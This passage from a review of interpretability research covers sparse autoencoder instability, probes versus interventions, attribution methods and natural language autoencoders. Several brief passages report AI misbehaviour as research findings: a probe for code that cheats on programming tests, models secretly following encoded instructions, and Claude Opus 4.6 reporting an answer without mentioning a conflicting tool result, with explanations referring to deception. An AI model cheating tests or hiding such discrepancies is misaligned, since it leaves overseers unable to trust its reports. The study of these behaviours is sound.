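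Too little training data explains some of the disagreement. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on the model Gemma 2 2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already good with 5 million. But more data does not remove all the disagreement, since in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

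These unstable features are hard to reproduce individually, but together they occupy roughly the same lower-dimensional region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 were confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the first group almost every time, but a feature learned for the second group reappeared in another run only about 25% of the time, because the SAEs found the same plane but divided it up differently.

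This is a problem for the defence based on level of detail. The unstable features seem more like city maps with the same scale but differently angled grids than like maps with different scales. The defence still has some force, because fixing the total number of features does not fix the level of detail for every topic. One run might split mathematics into algebra and geometry while another splits law into contracts and crimes. But the defence cannot explain the artificial data, where every run had the same 100 underlying features to find.

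Part of the disagreement between seeds is therefore method error that more data would reduce, and part is non-uniqueness. If a concept occupies a plane in the model, the disagreement also reflects the model's structure, which a list of separate directions represents poorly. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their artificial example does not prove that all unstable features arise this way.

Most of the unstable features had little effect on the reconstruction. Deleting them did much less damage than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. A user who wants only a good reconstruction may not need to worry about them, but a user who relies on one feature should check that it reappears. This may not always require training more SAEs, since *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* predicted a feature's stability from statistics of a single run with an AUC of 0.87.

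### When one direction dominates the activations

Sometimes a specific property of the model causes the instability. Many language models produce a few extremely large activation values at certain tokens, and those tokens then attract much of the attention from other tokens. Because of these large values, a single direction can account for most of the variance in the activations (97% in GPT-2).

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a TopK SAE can reconstruct the dominant direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. For example, the two features of the second dictionary in the table above contribute +5 and −4 to the second coordinate, which add up to the correct value of 1. Each training run finds a different set of features that cancel.

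They ranked GPT-2's SAE features by how much worse the model predicted text when each one was deleted from the reconstruction. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The features that looked most important were thus the least reproducible. Deleting one of them does so much damage mainly because it upsets the cancellation, so the damage is poor evidence that the model uses the feature as a unit. (Which features drive a particular behaviour is a separate question, which the next case takes up.)

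This is consistent with the finding that unstable features usually matter little. The reversal occurs only at the very top of the ranking, and across all features Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility.

They confirmed the cause by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Two Gemma models, in which the direction was less dominant, already had rates of around 90%. Adding a penalty on total strength to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 also raised the rate, from 6% to 95%.

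The dominant direction also makes reconstruction look better than it is. One SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Even after the correction, only 44% to 68% of all features reappeared in another run. Massive activations therefore explain why the most prominent features disagree, but not why many other features also differ between runs.

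### SAE features compared with ordinary probes

Dictionaries that vary from run to run could still be useful if their features captured concepts better than other methods do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as detecting front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

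Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data, then measured its AUC on separate test data. Choosing on the test data would have favoured SAEs unfairly, because trying more methods gives more chances of a high score by luck. When they added SAE classifiers to the options, they selected one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE classifiers also brought no overall improvement when training examples were scarce, the classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

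The choice of baseline had a large effect on the comparison. SAE classifiers beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token, on 19.6% when only the SAE classifiers could use all the tokens, and on 8.7% when both could.

A probe can seem to conflict with a feature because the feature's label is too broad. One SAE feature, automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the sentences, the AUC dropped to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. A probe that recognised the French sentences would disagree with the label, but not with what the feature detects, which is the English phrase.

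In the other case, the feature was right. It was active on ungrammatical sentences, but often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three large language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the official label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the SAE feature was more accurate than a probe trained on the official labels. The probe had learned to predict labels that were often wrong, though it could also be used to find some of the errors.

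These results count against the idea that SAEs isolate the concepts a model uses, because features that did so should make classification easier, especially with little data. But the evidence is indirect, and Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a classifier only a small advantage.

### Dictionaries with random directions

SAE features often have clear labels and useful effects, which might suggest that two different dictionaries are both valid. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this success requires a learned dictionary. They trained some SAEs with random, fixed dictionary directions, some with directions that had to stay close to random starting points, and some with a random, fixed encoder. They trained the rest of each SAE normally.

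The table compares their headline scores for these baselines with those for fully trained SAEs.

| Test | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting where a feature is active from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying a concept with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The strongest baseline is only partly random, so the result is less extreme than it may appear. Training could turn each of the baseline's directions by up to 37 degrees, because each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Unrelated directions in a space this large are nearly 90 degrees apart, so a turn of 37 degrees could still take a direction a long way towards something useful.

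With completely fixed directions, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Single-feature classification barely declined, and in one comparison both kinds of SAE scored 0.70. Among more than 70,000 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A random dictionary can therefore reproduce the classification result, and a nearly random one can also reproduce readable labels and successful edits. Good reconstruction depends more on learning the directions.

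Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat an SAE's features as one of several valid approximate decompositions, and to report how stable they are across seeds. Readable labels are not enough to show that a decomposition is valid. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the features could still get high interpretability scores. Few of those features were stable across seeds, however, so stability, unlike the labels, distinguished the trained model from the random one.

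Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none. The correct features could evidently be found in that setting, so the other designs failed because of method error, not because many dictionaries were equally right.

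### Disagreement among the scoring methods

Different ways of scoring features also disagree, so scoring the features of two conflicting dictionaries and keeping the better ones may not settle the conflict. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, compared five ways of scoring 56 features from a small language model. In the most direct one, a person sees five passages and tries to pick the only one on which the feature is inactive. People succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

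| Automatic score | What it tests | Correlation with human score |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection | Whether a language model can spot the odd one out | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | Whether a model can tell from a description if the highlighted words activate the feature | 0.69 |
| Detection | Whether a model can tell from a description if a passage activates the feature | 0.50 |
| Example embedding | Whether passages that activate the feature are similar to each other | 0.48 |

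Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Fuzzing and detection both depend on a written description, so a feature with an obvious pattern can get a low score because its description is poor. The intruder task needs no description. Kim and colleagues add that different language models often write contradictory descriptions of the same feature, and that a low score alone is not enough to tell whether the SAE or the description is at fault.

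The same score can also change when the feature stays the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random choice of example passages, the model that wrote the descriptions and their wording. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. For detection, the most stable score overall, reliability was above 0.8 when only the wording changed, but below 0.2 when only the example passages changed. The ten features that scored highest on detection with a new set of passages overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance.

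Together, these choices caused more variation than the design of the SAE, which accounted for at most 11%. Some features may be easier to interpret in one kind of text than another, but the scores also shifted between two similar collections of general web text.

The average interpretability score across an SAE's features can stay steady even when the individual scores change. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated the tests in SAEBench, the standard set of benchmarks for SAEs, with different random seeds, and an SAE's average score varied by only about 0.5%. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that their averages were steady. An average score may therefore be good enough to describe a whole SAE, but a researcher who uses individual scores to pick out a few features may be picking them almost at random.

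Benchmarks are also unreliable for ranking whole SAEs. Chanin found that two tests of how precisely deleting features removes a concept could give an SAE worse scores the longer it trained. The rankings from different tests had an average correlation of 0.44 for four very different SAEs, but 0.08 for four similar ones. Researchers often need to choose between similar SAEs, and the choice of benchmark could largely determine which one looked best. The most reliable test was a classification benchmark based on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, but even this did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

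## Truth and sentiment: probes, gradients and ablation pick different features

After choosing an SAE, a researcher still has to find which of its thousands of features matter for a particular behaviour. They can rank the features with a probe, by the gradient of the model's output, or by deleting features and measuring how the output changes. Two studies from 2026 compared such rankings, one for truth and one for sentiment, and both found large disagreements.

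Both build on the older distinction between information that a probe can decode from an activation and information that the model uses.

### Decodable and used

Researchers first had to check that a probe's accuracy reflected the model's activations and not just the probe's own learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The neural network's high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

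A probe that passes this check can still read information that the model ignores. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information from a model to test whether the model uses it. They trained a linear probe on activations from BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, and deleted the directions the probe used. They then trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They measured how well BERT predicted words from the altered activations, compared with an accuracy of about 94% before any removal.

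| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing that information did not harm word prediction. Removing random directions is an important control, because removing anything from an activation can damage it. For grammatical relations between words, the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the drop came from the number of dimensions removed.

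These results depend on the setting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, as in its original training, removing information about phrase boundaries did lower accuracy, by about one percentage point. They also suggest that an earlier layer may already have used this information.

Researchers can more easily tell what a model uses when they know how to solve its task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read the nesting depth from the activations, but deleting the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant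 pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by 1.4.

However, further interventions inside the attention mechanism showed that depth and distance information helped determine which bracket the model attended to. Deleting information at one point in a network therefore does not rule out that other parts use it.

The gap also appears in larger models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that all four models it tested held decodable information about a concept's category. In Qwen3 14B, however, changing the directions that carried this information had only a weak effect on the predicted words.

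### Two rankings for a truth probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to individual SAE features. They gave Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct true and false statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. The prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, and the model replied "True" or "False". A linear probe on its layer-20 activations still separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

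The researchers used an SAE with 16,384 features to break each activation into directions dᵢ with strengths zᵢ. They ranked the features in two ways. The first score measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe's direction *w*:

probe alignment = |w · dᵢ|.

The second measures how sensitive the model's answer is to a small change in the feature's strength:

gradient sensitivity = average of |∂M/∂zᵢ|, with M = logit(True) − logit(False).

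A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token, so the model prefers "True" when *M* is positive.

The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. These overlaps of roughly 12% are well above chance, since two random lists of 200 would share about 2.4 features. But the rank correlation between the scores was only 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then deleted sets of features by subtracting their contributions from the activation:

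h̃ = h − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the deleted features.

Deleting 16 features that ranked highly in both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%, the highest rate. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

The gap was smaller in a more careful test, where the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and measured the effect of deleting them on the other half. Deleting shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. The order of the three groups stayed the same, but probe-only features had a more than negligible effect.

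Before the deletion, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Deleting 16 shared features changed 86 of the "True" answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of the 90 "False" answers to "True" (4%). The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The deletion therefore made the model less likely to answer "True" but did not make it more honest.

A flip rate also misses effects too small to change the answer. Deleting the shared features flipped 14% of the answers to negated statements about animal classes but none of the answers to affirmative ones. The model may have given its original answers to the affirmative statements too high a probability for the deletion to flip them.

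### Unused features or a poor ranking?

The weak effect of the probe's top features has two possible explanations. The probe may rely on features that the model does not use, or the alignment score may have picked the wrong features because it does not account for how active each one is.

A feature's actual contribution to the probe's score is

zᵢ (w · dᵢ).

Suppose feature A has an alignment of 0.5 and a strength of 0.1, while feature B has an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 4. Multiplying the two gives contributions of 0.05 for A and 0.8 for B. A ranks first by alignment, although B contributes 16 times as much. Deleting A would change little even if the model were very sensitive to A's direction.

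Tiwari and colleagues tested this explanation with a selection that takes activity into account. They gave each feature a weight aᵢ between 0 and 1 and trained the weights so that

Σ aᵢ zᵢ (w · dᵢ)

stayed close to the probe's full score, with a penalty for large weights. This procedure used no information about the model's answers. Only 3 of the 16 features it chose were among the top 16 by alignment. The table shows the effect of deleting 16 features chosen in each way, averaged over five random seeds.

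| Features deleted | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware selection | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top 16 by probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top 16 by gradient sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The activation-aware selection flipped almost three times as many answers as the alignment ranking, so a large part of the original gap came from the ranking method. Removing the probe's entire direction from the activation flipped 18.1% of answers, about as many as the activation-aware selection did, so the model's answers depend on the direction that the probe reads. The researchers state that the failure is specific to ranking features by alignment alone, although the paper's title could suggest that the answers don't depend on this direction.

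Inactivity is at most part of the explanation. Deleting the top 16 features by alignment removed 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared features, so at least some of the top 16 were quite active. The signs of the top 16 may also matter. The alignment score uses absolute values, so it can select both features that push towards "True" and features that push towards "False", and the effects of deleting them together would partly cancel.

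In the larger shared sets, some features' effects did cancel out. Deleting 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, but deleting all 126 flipped only 10%, because the last 30 features pushed the answer the other way.

The gradient ranking has a similar weakness. For a small change, the effect of deleting a feature is approximately

change in M ≈ −zᵢ · ∂M/∂zᵢ.

The ranking used only the average absolute gradient, so it ignored each feature's strength and the direction of its effect. A feature with a steep gradient and a strength of zero would rank highly, even though deleting it would do nothing. The low flip rate of 5.4% is therefore evidence only against this way of using gradients.

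Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared features work better because they are both active and aligned with the probe. This explanation is uncertain because neither ranking measures activity. The gradient ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with average feature strength.

Probes that classify the statements equally well can give the most weight to almost entirely different features. The researchers also trained logistic regression probes with different strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and all of them reached at least 98% accuracy on their training data. They compared each probe's 30 most heavily weighted features with those of a probe trained without the penalty. The number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in both lists fell from 0.62 with a weak penalty to 0.07 with a strong one. The researchers chose their main probe partly because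 its method has no regularisation setting.

### Why probes mispredict interventions

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a more general reason for the conflict. A model's activation might have two coordinates that are always equal, (x, x), while its output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate would predict the output perfectly and would suggest that raising this coordinate by 1 raises the output by 1, but changing it alone does not change the output.

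More natural data would not help, because the two coordinates never differ on natural inputs. Guo and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the model, no statistic computed only from natural activations and outputs, such as a correlation or a probe weight, can determine the effect of moving an activation in a direction in which natural activations do not vary. Gradients can provide the missing information because researchers calculate them from the model itself.

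The paper splits the gap exactly into three terms:

probe's prediction − first-order effect = curvature + omitted variables − covariance.

Here the first-order effect is the change the gradient predicts. The curvature term arises when the slope the probe fits across many prompts differs from the model's average slope at those prompts. The omitted-variables term covers cases like the two equal coordinates, where the probe's input varies together with something the intervention doesn't change.

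The covariance term matters for deletions because their size depends on the prompt. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the slope of the model's output with respect to the feature is 1 when the feature is active and 0 when it is not. Deleting the feature lowers the output by 2 on half of the prompts, an average of 1. Multiplying the average strength by the average slope gives 1 × ½ = ½, half the true effect.

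Guo and colleagues tested their account on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple sums. When deleting a single feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17–35%.

The probe's figures are below 50% because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In three of the models, the probe predicted almost no change for about a third of the selected features, while the gradient predicted a change. Nearly all of these features were inactive at the last token, the only position the probe read, but active at earlier positions, where the deletion removed them. Part of the probe's failure therefore came from reading only one position when the deletion affected many.

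Choosing features by their predicted effect on the output also worked better than choosing them by correlation or probe weight. On every task and model, the features chosen this way had a larger average effect when the researchers deleted them on new prompts. Unlike the gradient ranking in the truth study, this method multiplies the gradient by the change the intervention makes.

Gradients are most accurate for small changes. When the researchers increased features by five times their maximum natural strength, the gradient's prediction was usually wrong by more than half its size.

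### Three methods that agree about sentiment

In the second study, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attribution methods with one another and with interventions. They used sentences from film reviews and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict from the SAE features whether a sentence was positive or negative. The linear probe was correct 76% of the time and the network 74%. Xie and Al-Moubayed then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input to score how much each SAE feature contributed to a probe's prediction.

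For the linear probe, the three methods must give identical scores. The probe computes a weighted sum of the feature strengths, so its slope with respect to feature *j* is the weight wⱼ everywhere. It makes no difference whether a method takes the slope at one point, averages it along a path or averages over orders of adding the features. Each method gives

score of j = wⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ),

where xⱼ is the feature's strength in the sentence and bⱼ is its average strength in 100 training sentences. In the loan example, gradient × input and SHAP disagreed about a linear model because one used a baseline of zero and the other the average applicant. Here all the methods use the same average, which removes the difference. The observed correlation of 1.000 is therefore a check on the code and provides no evidence that the scores describe GPT-2.

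The methods can differ on the neural network probe because its slopes depend on the input. For the 116 features the probe used, the rank correlations were 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient × input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient × input. None of the three methods correlated with the size of the probe's input weights (the highest correlation was 0.04).

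Some agreement was likely from the start, because the methods explain the same probe and measure contributions from the same average baseline. Two of them also explicitly multiply a slope by the distance from that baseline.

### Agreement without faithfulness to GPT-2

To measure the features' effects on GPT-2 itself, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each of the 116 features at the last token of a sentence. They recorded the change in

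logit("wonderful") − logit("awful"),

which shows whether GPT-2 leaned towards a positive or a negative next word. The table compares the attribution scores, averaged over 2,000 sentences, with the measured effects. "Size" is the rank correlation when both are taken as absolute values, and "direction" is the correlation when they keep their signs. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

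| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three attribution methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight alone | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The attribution methods agreed with each other much more closely than with the measured effects. Even the significant results for size are fragile. When the researchers repeated the test on ten random samples of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction, though samples that small could miss moderate effects.

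The attributions describe a probe's prediction, while the interventions measure GPT-2's preference between two words. A perfect explanation of the probe could therefore fail the intervention test if the probe and GPT-2 used the features differently, so these results do not show that the methods explained the probes badly. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, because researchers usually want to draw conclusions about the language model. But the attributions and interventions conflict at least partly because they target different quantities. The agreement between the three methods may be poor evidence about GPT-2 even if it is good evidence about the probe.

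For the linear probe, the near-zero correlation for direction has a simpler cause. The average score of a feature is

wⱼ × (average strength in the 2,000 test sentences − average strength in the 100 training sentences).

The test and training sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference between a feature's average strength in each is mostly sampling noise. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2, and its average strength happens to be 0.47 in the test sentences and 0.50 in the training sentences. Its average attribution score is 2 × (0.47 − 0.50) = −0.06, although the feature always counts towards a positive review. The probe weight keeps the correct sign, which helps to explain why it predicted the direction of the effects better than the attribution scores did.

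Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, because a feature's strength in one sentence can differ greatly from its average. In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared the two kinds of score by deleting features one at a time from 100 sentences. Among features active in a sentence, the linear probe's sentence-level scores correlated at 0.14 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores.

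When the comparison included many inactive features, sentence-level scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the size of the effects, compared with −0.27 for averaged scores. Deleting an inactive feature has no effect, so sentence-level scores had an advantage because they reflect which features are active. When the researchers included only active features, the correlations were 0.20 for sentence-level scores and 0.29 for averaged ones. As in the truth study, a difference that seemed to be about what the model uses came largely from whether a ranking took activity into account.

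### The planted-word test

A weak correlation could mean that the attributions are wrong or that the experiment is too insensitive to confirm them. To separate these possibilities, Xie and Al-Moubayed made edits whose effect on sentiment they knew in advance. In the deletion test, they took sentences with exactly one word from a list of sentiment words and removed that word. In the insertion test, they took sentences with no such words and added a clause such as "it was wonderful."

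GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions, so the measurement was usable but noisy. The researchers then checked whether the attribution scores could distinguish features whose strength had changed from randomly chosen ones.

| Score | AUC for insertions | AUC for deletions |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the individual sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
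| Average score from the three methods | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Probe weight alone | 0.610 | 0.503 |

The scores often identified the features that changed after an insertion, but they were close to chance for deletions. The researchers suggest that removing a word changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out. Another possible reason is that features activated by the deleted word are no longer active in the edited sentence, so an attribution method applied to the edited sentence has little to detect.

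The two tests also differ in where the edit occurs. The inserted word always comes at the end of the sentence, next to the token where the researchers read the features, while a deleted word can be much earlier. The gap between 0.792 and 0.520 could therefore be partly due to distance, not just to whether a word was added or removed. A fairer test would add and remove the same word at the same position.

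The average scores, which are the same for every sentence, did as well on insertions as the sentence-level scores. This suggests that a high AUC mostly reflects choosing features that respond to sentiment words in general. The AUC also measures only which features changed, not which ones affected GPT-2. When the researchers measured the effects by deleting features from the edited sentences, the effects correlated with sentence-level SHAP at 0.54 for insertions and 0.25 for deletions. So the experiment could detect some faithful attributions when the cause was strong and close to the last token.

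### Limits of the deletion tests

Each study used one task, one SAE, and one layer of one small or medium-sized model. Another SAE might have produced different features to rank, since an SAE's dictionary can change between training runs. The larger comparison by Guo and colleagues shows that the gap between probes and interventions is not limited to Gemma or GPT-2, but it also examined only one layer per model.

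SAE features also leave out part of the activation. In the truth study, the reconstruction error was 21% on a normalised scale, and no ranking of features can account for what the SAE missed. The researchers tried the same procedure on a second probe, in Qwen3-8B, which detects code that cheats on programming tests. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of this probe's score. Deleting 50 selected features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the original activation. Tiwari and colleagues therefore drew no causal conclusions about this probe.

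Deletion can also exaggerate a component's importance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between removing the information a component carries and inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replaced each component's output with the constant value that did the least damage. For the median attention head or MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, this did 11.1% as much damage as setting the output to zero. Most of the importance measured by zeroing was therefore due to spoofing.

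The problem may be smaller for SAE features, because zero is a normal value for a feature that is inactive on most inputs. But deleting 16 features at once can create a combination that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They also found that several common interventions, and even SAE reconstruction without deletion, move activations away from their natural distribution.

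Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use, such as the dormant unit in the copying network of Makelov and colleagues. In the truth study, every answer after deletion was still "True" or "False", so the model had not broken down completely, but it may have reached those answers through a pathway it does not normally use.

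In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and kept these pathways inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so they knew which interventions succeeded only because of a planted pathway. Measuring how far an intervention moved the activation from its nearest natural neighbour did not identify these cases. On a task about pronouns, this measure had an AUC between 0.21 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

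A better test restricted later neurons to their natural range and measured how much of the effect disappeared. It had an AUC of at least 0.82 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside that range, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. About 30% did in one subject-verb agreement test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the researchers had deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These experiments swapped or shifted activations rather than deleting SAE features, so they don't show how many of the flipped answers in Gemma came from the model's normal computation.

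## Natural-language explainers: when the description and the experiment differ

Learned explainers return sentences, such as "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'", while probes and attribution methods return numbers that a person still has to interpret. These sentences can convey more than the numbers, including what the model is about to do and why. Researchers can test such descriptions with experiments on the model. When the description and the experimental result differ, the explainer may be wrong, or the description and the experiment may address different questions.

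### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on questions whose answers they could work out from the text. For example, the target model might be told to talk like a pirate, and the oracle would have to describe the assistant's tone.

Nobody has labels for a model's hidden goals or unstated beliefs, so an oracle can find them only if its training carries over to new kinds of question. The secret-word test showed that it does to some extent. In another test, the target models secretly followed encoded instructions in their prompts. The oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best other interpretability method.

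The question can influence an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

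### Natural language autoencoders

The main method in that paper, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs neither a question nor labelled answers. It consists of two modified copies of the target model:

activation h → verbalizer → text z → reconstructor → estimated activation ĥ.

The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a token and writes a description of a few short passages. The reconstructor sees only this text and estimates the original activation. Training minimises the average of

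‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to smaller errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report performance as the share of variance recovered:

share = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the share of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

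This objective does not require the text to be readable or true, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries of the text that came before each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries when prompted to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. This first stage recovered about 30 to 40% of the variance, and a penalty during later training kept the verbalizer close to the same style. The form of the descriptions therefore comes partly from another model's guesses. However, the descriptions do not seem to contain a hidden code, because paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the recovered variance only slightly.

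### A planned rhyme and a reused answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model tended to end the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

To test whether this plan affected the output, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the two estimated activations. They then added this difference to the model's activation at the line break,

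h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

The choice of layer may explain part of the failure. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that the description was false.

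In the second case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had set to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and later returned to this stored answer.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how SAE features contribute to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. The final answer drew on both the earlier result and the tool's result, but more on the earlier one. This supports the NLA's account of where the answer came from, but also indicates that the model didn't simply ignore the tool's result.

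The descriptions also referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer. The graph traces the source of the number, so it cannot confirm or rule out an intention to deceive. The references did not appear at earlier tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model was registering the discrepancy.

### Invented details

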